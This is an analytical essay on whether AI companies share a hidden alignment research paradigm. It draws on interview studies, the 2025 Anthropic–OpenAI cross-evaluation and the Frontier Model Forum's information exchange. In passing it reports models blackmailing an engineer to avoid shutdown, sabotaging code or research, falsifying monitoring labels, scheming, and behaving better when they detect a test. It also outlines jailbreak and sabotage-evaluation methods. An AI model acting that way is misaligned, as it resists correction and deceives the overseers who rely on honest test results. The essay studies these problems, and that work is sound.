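For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight in product development and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. For the researchers, a better score was often enough, and one said that a paper that didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. People in product development and policy were harder to satisfy. A poor score could stop a project, but one software developer had never seen anyone make a critical launch decision because of a benchmark. Many were building their own tests. One product researcher who worked on safety features said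 that company policy defined what counted as safe, so no public benchmark would fit.

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks. Four of them worked in industry at the time of the interviews, which took place between November 2025 and January 2026. They said that companies needed safety evaluations to make important decisions, but did not use published benchmarks for this. Their companies relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One participant called this "a developing ecosystem which constantly adapts". One participant had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any other developer had used it.

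If this is typical, someone who studies the public benchmarks is studying tests that the companies don't use, but five interviews can't show that it is. Even if 40 per cent of industry developers relied on published benchmarks, a random sample of four would include none of them about 13 per cent of the time. This sample wasn't random either, since Li and colleagues recruited mostly through their own contacts and social media. They did not name anyone's employer, so perhaps none of the four worked at a frontier company. The participants' subjects were mental health, bias, toxicity, well-being and the range of people's values. These are everyday harms, and a company might test for them quite differently from how it tests whether a model deceives its developers. The study by Hardy and colleagues is larger but no more representative of frontier companies, and its participants included a nurse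 and a venture capitalist.

Anthropic's September system card also shows that the finding does not hold for every frontier company. It reports results on several published benchmarks, including ones for honesty, social bias and resistance to hidden instructions. It also reports results on tests that Anthropic built and keeps largely to itself, such as a set of 110 web-browsing situations that each contain a planted attack. There is a good technical reason to keep such tests private. One of Li and colleagues' participants argued that a test question is valid only until somebody shares it, because developers will then train their models on it. So a company could keep a test secret even if everyone in the field agreed on how to design one.

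The interviews also suggest that people inside the companies may not agree with one another. An academic participant had asked clinical psychiatrists to label harmful answers about mental health, and the psychiatrists struggled to agree even after group discussions and several rounds of labelling. One industry participant saw such disagreement as a flaw that benchmark builders should try to remove. Another thought that people differ about safety, so a good benchmark should represent the whole range of opinion. Practitioners with a shared exemplar are supposed to accept the same solution to the same problem, but these two would not.

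### The repair of Claude's blackmail problem

The best-documented candidate for an exemplar is a problem Anthropic found in 2025. Its researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. An Anthropic alignment researcher, quoted in Willison (2026), said the point was to give policymakers a visceral example of the risk. But the exercise also gave researchers a problem to work on.

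Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Claude's safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, or training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Third, the safety training might have had a gap, which Claude filled with what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction about dangerous AI. They concluded that the gap was mostly responsible. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, while the test required the model to act alone with software tools. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

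They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas:

| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with better ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| A set of those examples nearly three times as large | about 1% |
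| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The advice conversations looked very little like the test, because the user had the dilemma and Claude only helped to think it through. Surprisingly, training on them matched the best of the other results with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did best on a broader audit.

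This resembles Kuhn's puzzle-solving. The researchers could test rival explanations and measure whether a fix had worked. Their lessons for other problems included teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour and training it on many kinds of situation. Anthropic has applied these methods to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5.

### Knowing that a method works and knowing when

If a team can repeat a procedure without agreeing on why it works or when it will fail, it has standard engineering but not yet a paradigm. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why Claude learns its constitution better from documents than from conversations. They also wrote thousands of stories in which AI characters set healthy boundaries and handle criticism calmly, but any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

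It matters more if practitioners can't tell when a method will fail than if they don't know why it works, because an exemplar has to help people recognise which new problems resemble the old one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they agreed well enough about when to use it.

The evidence on this is mixed. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas much like those in the test, the model almost stopped blackmailing people. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character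 often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Kutasov and colleagues can be right that some training carries over well while Lindsey is right that much of it doesn't. But practitioners would then need to predict which training will carry over, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can do this.

Someone who believes companies already share a hidden paradigm can fairly argue that a method may generalise well even when the model doesn't. Researchers might have to retrain Claude for each new kind of situation, yet know exactly how to do it each time. That would be puzzle-solving, though laborious. It would help less with failures that nobody has noticed yet, which are the ones that worry alignment researchers most.

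### Unsolved puzzles and doubtful solutions

The defender can also reply that normal science always has unsolved puzzles. Electricians adopted Franklin's theory despite its gaps. A mature field can still face an enormous problem, so alignment research could have a paradigm even though, as Kutasov and colleagues write, nobody has solved the alignment of superintelligent AI.

This reply works as long as practitioners trust their way of telling when a puzzle is solved. Kuhn's jigsaw solver can see when the picture is complete, but alignment researchers have sometimes been suspicious of results that looked like success. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discusses one such case. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model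 might have been behaving well because it recognised the tests, so Anthropic's researchers altered its internal activity to make it less aware of being evaluated.

This difficulty seems to be growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) reviewed the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's own tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to trust a good score.

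Anthropic's tests are also better at ranking models than at establishing whether a model is safe enough. Hardy and colleagues' participants in product development and policy had the same complaint about benchmarks generally. Anthropic tries to fill this gap with a structured argument in its *Risk Report* (2026). One of the report's main claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based partly on the company's experience with earlier models. In the same year, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The September system card attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The audit scores had given no comparable cause for alarm.

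If a perfect score can mean either success or that the model detected the test, researchers don't yet have a reliable way to recognise a solution. Mature sciences have trouble with their instruments too, though, and Anthropic's researchers are at least measuring how often models detect tests and may be on the way to an accepted standard.

### Puzzles that a machine can solve

The standards are clearer for some problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round safeguards. Working on one failure at a time, an agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip and checked the result on public benchmarks.

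The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours on the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

This is probably the best evidence that part of alignment has become puzzle-solving, because a problem that an agent can take from the literature to a working fix must have fairly clear rules and a stock of known techniques. But it is poor evidence for a *hidden* paradigm, because the agents worked from published papers and benchmarks. If the essential know-how existed only inside companies, we would expect a literature search to be much less useful. The study doesn't show that unpublished knowledge is worthless, though, since the agents may have had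 other advantages, such as being able to try many more ideas than a person can in eight hours.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures because others had already found ways to measure them. They contrast these failures with problems such as overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, where no benchmark can settle whether a method works. Anthropic announced the results in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), where it called measuring the success of alignment research, as opposed to counting common failures, "enormously challenging". It added that its audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody had tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

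### Sharing exemplars while hiding them

The companies have problems in common. In July 2026, Anthropic published four new case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Their researchers also make some similar choices. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from an ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models to problems with more direct practical value. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, which had spent years trying to understand models completely by breaking them into parts.

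Two rival interpretability teams publicly reconsidered their research programmes and made much the same change. They may well share a sense of which work is productive, but neither was solving puzzles within a programme it took for granted. The views that the companies visibly share in interpretability therefore include doubts about the older approach.

It is less clear that the companies share solutions. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other companies will adopt their methods, but warn that those companies' models might respond differently and that undocumented details might matter. The warning would be less necessary if staff elsewhere already used the same methods. Companies' methods may also differ in ways that one company's documents can't show.

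A hidden paradigm would require rival companies to share exemplars that outsiders can't see. Rivals can most easily share exemplars by publishing them, as Anthropic did with its fix for blackmail by its models, but then outsiders can read about them too. Unlike the weapons laboratories, AI companies have no common owner, so they would have to share exemplars secretly through private conversations, a few formal exchanges and employees who change jobs.

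Skilled judgement could spread in this way. The most important step in the advice experiment may have depended on it, because it involved judging what a really good answer was and rewriting the weaker ones. Claude did the rewriting using the relevant part of the constitution, so some of the tacit skill is now available to outsiders, who can use the model and read the document. The published account still omits some details of Anthropic's data and training set-up, which might matter a great deal to an outsider trying to repeat the work.

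### Traces a hidden paradigm should leave

Thousands of people work at the frontier companies, and many of them talk, teach, write and change jobs. If they shared a paradigm, it should show up indirectly even if nobody published it.

Hiring can offer evidence of a shared paradigm, because employers in a mature field can ask for people who have mastered the standard methods. Joe Carlsmith had led a team at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that investigated the potential impact of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that his new job was to help design Claude's character and constitution. Anthropic was therefore still recruiting from outside the industry to work on the document its routine starts from. This is only mild evidence of unsettled foundations, because a constitution raises moral questions that no technical paradigm could answer.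 Carlsmith also showed his post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, so even news about hiring can pass through the publication filter.

Textbooks and courses give mixed evidence of a shared paradigm. A course by MAIA, a student group at MIT, recommends several posts from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including one on catching deceptive models with simple probes and another on why deception detectors are hard to evaluate. Kuhn told historians to look for recurring examples like these, so the companies do seem to be supplying some of the field's standard cases. But the course also asks students for the strongest arguments for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI. Physics courses don't usually ask students to debate whether to rely on Newton's second law, so the exercise suggests that the field hasn't yet agreed on whether to rely on interpretability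 for this purpose.

Staff moves should be especially good evidence of whether companies share a hidden paradigm. If they do, someone who moves between companies should find the new team's problems and standards familiar, and someone who leaves the industry could tell outsiders that the field is less confused than it looks. When French-Owen, Gao and Adler discussed OpenAI's unpublished safety research, none of them described a stock of solved problems that outsiders hadn't heard of. This is weak evidence on its own, because former employees may have to keep secrets and tacit knowledge is hard to describe.

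The questions that insiders ask are more informative. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes open problems that members of the company's Alignment Science team considered important. One was how to measure how aligned an AI system is. The team wrote that current measurements focus on relatively surface-level properties, and it conceded that many of the deeper questions were vague or ill-defined. A list of open problems leaves out the solved ones, and the team wanted outsiders to take up work that it lacked the capacity to do itself. But people who ask how to measure alignment are asking what would count as success, rather than how to solve a well-defined puzzle.

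*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) is adapted from a document that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote for colleagues about a month earlier. He thought that most current models were pretty well aligned, but he was still very worried about future ones. If his colleagues had agreed on how to align those, he would have had little reason to explain why the problem was hard. They may have disagreed with him, though, and a memo that its writer chose to publish isn't a random sample of internal discussion. Researchers at a company known for its concern about safety may also have reasons to stress what is left to do.

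### How much silence should count

Some of these traces suggest a partly shared public literature, and others suggest that foundational questions are still open. None reveals a set of solved problems that several companies share and outsiders don't know about. We can use Bayes' rule, with illustrative numbers, to estimate how much the lack of such evidence should lower our confidence in a hidden paradigm.

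Suppose that before looking for traces, we think there is a 30 per cent chance that the companies share a hidden paradigm. If they do, we expect silence only 30 per cent of the time, because so many people would know about it. If they don't, we expect silence 95 per cent of the time. The remaining 5 per cent allows for false signs, such as a former employee who exaggerates. Then:

P(paradigm | silence) = (0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.09 / 0.755 ≈ 0.12

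Out of 1,000 such cases, 300 would have a hidden paradigm, and 90 of those would be silent. Of the 700 without one, 665 would be silent. Only 90 of the 755 silent cases, or about 12 per cent, would therefore have a hidden paradigm.

The result depends heavily on how well the companies keep secrets. If secrecy were tighter, silence would be more likely even with a paradigm, so it would tell us less:

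| Chance of silence if there is a hidden paradigm | Chance of a hidden paradigm after silence |
|---|---|
| 30% | 12% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 80% | 27% |
| 95% | 30% |

In the bottom row, silence is equally likely whether or not the companies share a paradigm, so our estimate stays at 30 per cent. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 60 per cent and accepted the other original numbers would end at 32 per cent.

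The 30 per cent estimate may be too low for the chance that outsiders would find no trace of a hidden paradigm. The *Shallow review* tries to include work at an early or unclear stage, but Arb Research, which produced it, admits that it mostly captures work that someone could already write a paper about. Outsiders who search for traces may also miss earlier work. The traces are not independent either. If hiring, teaching, staff moves and insiders' questions each had a 70 per cent chance of revealing nothing, and were independent, all four would reveal nothing only 24 per cent of the time. But one strict confidentiality agreement could suppress several of them at once, and if either all four revealed something or none did, the figure would be 70 per cent.

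Tighter secrecy helps the argument less than the table suggests, because it would also make it harder for rival companies to share exemplars. If strict secrecy raised the chance of silence to 80 per cent but also halved the initial chance of a shared paradigm, from 30 to 15 per cent, the chance of a shared paradigm after silence would be about 13 per cent, almost the same as before. Strict secrecy fits much better with a separate paradigm inside each company than with a shared one.

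## Whether each company has its own research tradition

Even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't share a hidden paradigm, each could have its own research tradition, with problems, methods and standards that its rivals don't share. We can look for such traditions by checking whether researchers at different companies pick the same problems, use each other's tools and accept each other's results.

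Whether companies accept each other's results matters most in judging whether they share a research tradition. Whether they use the same software matters less, because two teams can run the same software and still disagree about whether a model has passed, or use different software and trust each other's conclusions.

### A paradigm for a hundred people

Since a scientific community in Kuhn's sense may have only a hundred members, one company's alignment staff could have a puzzle-solving paradigm while the field as a whole had none. Whether this would count as maturity depends on whether they and their rivals study different things or approach the same subject from incompatible viewpoints. Solid-state physicists and field theorists form separate communities because they study different things, and nobody thinks physics is immature as a result. Kuhn reserved "schools" for communities that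 approach the same subject from incompatible viewpoints. He thought schools were rare in the sciences and that competition between them usually ended quickly.

All three companies are trying to stop models from deceiving people and helping criminals. If each had its own routine for this and rejected the others' evidence of success, they would be rival schools, even if the work felt settled to their own staff.

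Engineers can differ more mildly. Computers on modern Airbus airliners stop pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing generally lets pilots override such limits. The two companies have distinct design traditions, but their aircraft have to pass much the same certification tests, and an engineer at one can understand why the other's aircraft passed. Alignment could likewise be a mature field with distinct company traditions if researchers who disagreed about how to build a safe model agreed on how to recognise one.

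### Three methods with a common ancestor

The companies' methods have a common source. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an AI system's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second model to predict the answers and used its predictions to reward the system. This taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code. All three companies later trained chatbots in a similar way.

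The method needs many human judgements, and the people who make them don't have to write down their standards. Each company has since tried to write down more of those standards.

*Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human. The researchers asked people to try to make Sparrow break a particular rule, then used the results to train a model that recognises violations.

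Three months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer using a written principle, and revises it. They then train the model on the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace the human judgements about harm that the 2017 method would use. Anthropic has since moved from a list of separate principles to a long constitution that explains its reasons, and has added the training on documents and stories that Kutasov and colleagues describe.

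OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in May 2024. In *Deliberative Alignment*, published that December, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described a way to train models on written safety policies. They give a request and the relevant policy to a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. A second model, which can also see the policy, picks the best examples. They then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it has to learn the policy and recall it when needed. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge that can read the policy.

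DeepMind's fullest public account of its approach is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes two lines of defence against misaligned models. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers. The second is to limit the damage if training fails, by monitoring the model and restricting its access, much as an employer would with an untrustworthy employee.

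### Differences in wording and in substance

Some of these differences are only in vocabulary. A constitution, a Model Spec and a list of rules are all written statements of how a model should behave, and researchers have begun to treat them as one kind of thing. An Anthropic post on work by its research fellows and the company Thinking Machines Lab describes "model specifications" as a foundation of alignment, and gives Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment as two companies' ways of using them. In May 2026 Anthropic called one of its techniques "model spec midtraining", although "Model Spec" is the name of OpenAI's document.

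Other terms also overlap. DeepMind's "amplified oversight" is close to what Anthropic called "scalable oversight" in 2022. OpenAI's "chain of command" ranks the company's instructions first, then developers', then users'. Anthropic's constitution calls the same three types of parties "principals" and assigns them different degrees of trust, in roughly the same order.

The companies differ substantively in how much they rely on rules. OpenAI's Model Spec resolves many conflicts by asking who gave an instruction and how much authority they had. Anthropic keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, but mostly wants Claude to understand the reasons for good behaviour and use its judgement. Each company is betting that its approach will carry over better to new situations. A rule is easier to check, but its writers may not have thought of a particular case. A model with good judgement might handle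 that case better, though this is harder to predict.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to recall a policy and reason about it before answering, whereas Anthropic's character training is meant to shape Claude's behaviour whether or not Claude reasons first. If this difference matters, switching off reasoning should worsen the behaviour of a model trained with OpenAI's method more than it worsens Claude's.

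DeepMind's emphasis on what to do if training fails is mostly a difference of degree, because Anthropic and OpenAI also work on monitoring models that might be misaligned. Someone who read only one document from each company could easily mistake its subject for the company's research tradition.

Differences in how companies' models behave are not enough to show that the companies have different research traditions either. In October 2025, Anthropic described research that used more than 300,000 scenarios to make models choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, but so did some models from the same company. Even a consistent difference between companies might only show that they wanted different products, and they could still share the same approach to research.

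### How the companies tested each other's models

The best evidence about whether two companies accept the same results comes from the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal evaluations on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could see how the model itself behaved.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models. The tests covered four subjects:

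- **Conflicting instructions.** The model had to keep a password secret, for example, while a user tried to trick it into revealing it.
- **Jailbreaks**, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions in about 20 versions each, with tricks such as translating a question or asking how people did something in the past.
- **Hallucination**, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. The models had to answer factual questions without looking anything up.
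- **Scheming.** OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research had built 13 situations that tempted a model to break a promise, sabotage some code or claim to have finished an impossible task. They ran each situation 100 times.

Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, AI agents based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models and looked for worrying behaviour. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, in open-ended sessions of about 100 turns. Researchers also built fictional situations by hand in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a person medical care. Another set of tests, SHADE-Arena, measured how well models could sabotage a task without getting caught.

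The companies chose overlapping but different problems. OpenAI spent much of its effort on passwords, conflicting instructions and factual errors. Anthropic looked more at sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), blackmail and how a model behaves over a long conversation. OpenAI wrote that many of Anthropic's tests closely matched its own research agenda, but that some covered more specialised subjects, such as "Spirituality & Gratitude", "Bizarre Behavior" and whistleblowing.

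On two broad subjects, we can set the results side by side:

| Subject | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming and other misaligned behaviour | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse | o3 was better aligned than Opus 4 in most respects; o4-mini was often more worrying than either Claude model |
| Harmful requests | o3, o4-mini and both Claude models mostly resisted jailbreaks; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse | o3 and both Claude models mostly resisted; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often helped |

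Both companies concluded that o3 was better behaved than Opus 4, although they used different tests. This agreement is encouraging, particularly because Anthropic ranked a rival's model above its own. But it doesn't prove much, because two testers choosing at random would agree about a pair of models half the time.

OpenAI and Anthropic got different results for o4-mini, probably because they tested different things. The model resisted OpenAI's jailbreaks but was quite willing to help with harmful requests in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI used tricks to get the model to break its rules, while Anthropic often gave it permissive instructions at the start and then asked directly. A model could be good at spotting tricks and still be too obedient to whoever sets it up. If this is true of o4-mini, both results are right, but either one alone would give a reader the wrong impression of the model.

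The results also weakly supported the idea that the companies use reasoning differently. OpenAI's reasoning models usually resisted jailbreaks better than its other models. Claude sometimes did worse with reasoning switched on, and in a test where a model had to tutor a student without giving away the answers, Sonnet 4 without reasoning easily beat Opus 4 with it. We might expect this if OpenAI's models had learned to reason about safety policies and Claude relied more on trained habits. But the models differed in many other ways, and o4-mini did badly on scheming despite its reasoning.

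### Results that could not be compared

Some problems came from the companies' software. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* notes that most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that didn't suit OpenAI's interface, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests required writing the beginning of a model's reply for it, which OpenAI doesn't let outsiders do. Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because the model was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports", as quoted in VentureBeat. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results.

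OpenAI had similar difficulties. Its models accept a "developer message", which ranks above anything a user writes. With this message, o3 scored above 0.98 on the tutoring test and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left the message out to make the comparison fairer, and tested its own models without a safeguard that developers would normally use.

Many of OpenAI's tests were also biased in Claude's favour. Its staff had found the conversations most likely to fool OpenAI's models and then replayed them word for word to Claude. Conversations chosen this way will probably work less well on another company's model, even if that model is no harder to fool. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned against simple comparisons. The scheming tests showed almost no difference between the companies' models, which was more surprising because OpenAI and Apollo had developed nearly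 all of those tests against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models.

The errors in OpenAI's automatic scoring reveal more about company traditions. On the jailbreak test, Claude scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read many of the supposed failures and concluded that most of the gap came from scoring errors. The program recognised blunt refusals but often penalised a model that declined politely and suggested something harmless, as the Claude models tended to do. In one example, a landlord asked how to hide his prejudice against some tenants. Opus 4 advised him to use only legal criteria, such as income and rental history, and to apply them to everyone, but the program marked this as a failure.

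The program therefore worked less well on another company's style of refusal. But when OpenAI's staff read Claude's answers, they judged them to be good. The two companies' researchers seem to have shared some standards that the program could not measure.

Something similar happened when OpenAI told models to speak only in poems and then simulated a medical emergency. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain advice. They all failed the test, which measured instruction following, but OpenAI counted this as a success for alignment. Kuhn's account of exemplars would predict that a shared judgement overrides the written rule in this way. Still, these were easy cases, and almost anyone outside alignment research would have reached the same judgement.

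The companies' disagreement over factual questions was harder to settle. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, so they made few false statements but were often unhelpful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more questions, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. On one set of questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models.

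Suppose that a cautious model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 15 right, while a bold one answers 90 and gets 45 right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs w points, their scores are:

cautious model = 15 − 15w

bold model = 45 − 45w

The bold model wins if w is below one, and the cautious model wins if w is above one. These numbers are invented, but they show that people have to decide how bad a false statement is compared with a refusal before more testing could settle which model is better. OpenAI agreed that refusing was better than being wrong, but thought that Claude's refusals limited its usefulness. Kuhn accepted that members of one community could weigh their shared values differently, so this disagreement doesn't by itself make the companies rival schools.

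### Why there has been no second exercise

Anthropic hoped that comparing notes would help the field mature. *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic's alignment team as writing that "the science of alignment evaluations is new and far from mature". The team added that companies do much of this work internally and publish it late or not at all. Anthropic also argued that no single team can explore all the ways to design a test.

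People inside a frontier company say directly here that their field is immature and that much of it is hidden from outsiders. They had seen Anthropic's unpublished work and did not think it made the science of evaluation mature. But they could not see most of OpenAI's or DeepMind's unpublished work, and they were writing about evaluation, not alignment as a whole.

Both companies described the exercise as useful. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run but thought more standardized software would make future ones easier. Anthropic was glad of the precedent but expected closely coordinated projects to be only a small part of its safety testing.

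No second exchange of this kind had become public by early December 2026. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), the deal that The Information described as close had reached the stage of formal contracts before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of other reporting, so the details are uncertain.

Ehsan suggests several reasons why such deals are hard to make. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. If a company released a model after a rival had warned that it was dangerous, anyone harmed by the model could also use the warning as evidence in court. These reasons are plausible, but nobody has shown that any of them ended the talks.

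Anthropic has continued with half of the exercise on its own. For its case studies of July 2026, it ran simulations on models from six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. One company's tests can therefore work on other companies' models, but the simulations don't show whether the other five companies accept the results or how Claude would do on tests that rivals keep private.

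### How people and tools carry methods between companies

Staff have carried methods from one company to another for years. Jan Leike helped write the 2017 paper at DeepMind, later led alignment research at OpenAI, and then moved to Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it at OpenAI, left to co-found Anthropic. Amelia Glaese was the first author of DeepMind's paper on Sparrow and the last author of OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment. Carlini also moved from DeepMind to Anthropic. With people like these in senior positions, each company is unlikely to have developed its methods in isolation.

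Even modest movement of researchers between companies mixes their traditions fairly quickly. Suppose that a company has 100 alignment researchers who have worked only there, and that each year ten chosen at random leave and ten arrive from rivals. After five years, about 41 will have worked at another company, since 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. The real figure could be much lower if the company hires mainly from universities, or if most departing staff are recent arrivals. Newcomers may also adopt their colleagues' habits rather than pass on their own.

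Results also spread through informal conversations, as a former OpenAI employee said. Some outside evaluators now work with more than one company. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR among the four groups that OpenAI invited in November 2026.

Companies also release tools that their rivals can use. Besides Petri, Anthropic has released Bloom, which builds tests for whatever behaviour a researcher wants to measure, and AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models with hidden behaviours that researchers deliberately gave them. AuditBench could work like the exercises in a physics textbook, because every team can try to find the same hidden behaviours and compare its answers with the known ones. Anthropic has also released the software that its automated researchers used, so that others can align their own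 models.

But researchers at OpenAI could download Petri and still make every important decision with their own tests. The clearest public examples of shared tools in the 2025 exercise came from universities. OpenAI based its jailbreak test on StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark, and its password tests on research by Toyer and others, who had begun this work at Berkeley. Some of a company's internal evaluations may therefore apply public methods to private test questions.

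Researchers at different companies also write papers together. OpenAI mentions one paper in which researchers from several companies, including Anthropic, agreed that reading a model's written reasoning is an effective but fragile way to detect scheming. In the 2025 exercise soon afterward, o3 usually wrote openly about its plans to lie, while Opus 4 often behaved deceptively without using any language about lying. Researchers at both companies could therefore agree on the method and still find that it worked better on one company's models.

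The companies also publish small results in similar ways. Anthropic uses its Alignment Science Blog for early findings that don't justify a full paper, and OpenAI has a blog of "informal updates" on alignment. Kuhn counts short reports for fellow specialists among the signs of a mature science. Anyone can read these blogs, so they help connect the companies to each other and to outsiders.

### The Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange

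The companies can also share information privately under a Frontier Model Forum agreement of March 2025, which Amazon and Meta signed too. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members can share: vulnerabilities, such as new jailbreaks; threats, such as a group trying to steal a model; and capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

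The list doesn't include alignment methods. A company could use the channel to warn the others that its model had become dangerously good at acting on its own, because "model autonomy" counts as a capability of concern. But the agreement doesn't cover how a company trained a model to be honest, or which attempts failed. The Frontier Model Forum's current page, *FMF Information Sharing*, still lists the same three categories.

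In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and "enhanced safety protocols". It also described guidance, with data sets for testing, on how models should respond to questions whose answers have both innocent and dangerous uses, such as some questions about viruses. The Forum planned to let other frontier companies take part and to share some material too sensitive to publish.

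A confidential set of hard questions, with agreed good answers and a common test, would closely resemble a set of exemplars that only companies can see. So the Forum's members may be starting to develop a hidden paradigm for preventing misuse. There is much less reason to think they are doing this for alignment. Outsiders who hear that the companies "share safety information" could easily miss the difference.

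It is also hard to tell how much the exchange affects anyone's work. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details about how the exchange operates are public. The Forum says the information has helped its members make their systems safer, but it gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check.

### Contracts, competition law and duplicated work

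In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had used non-compete terms to bar some of its staff in Britain from working for a rival for up to a year. Anyone who waits a year will arrive with outdated knowledge. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally doesn't enforce non-compete terms against employees, so researchers there can move between companies more freely.

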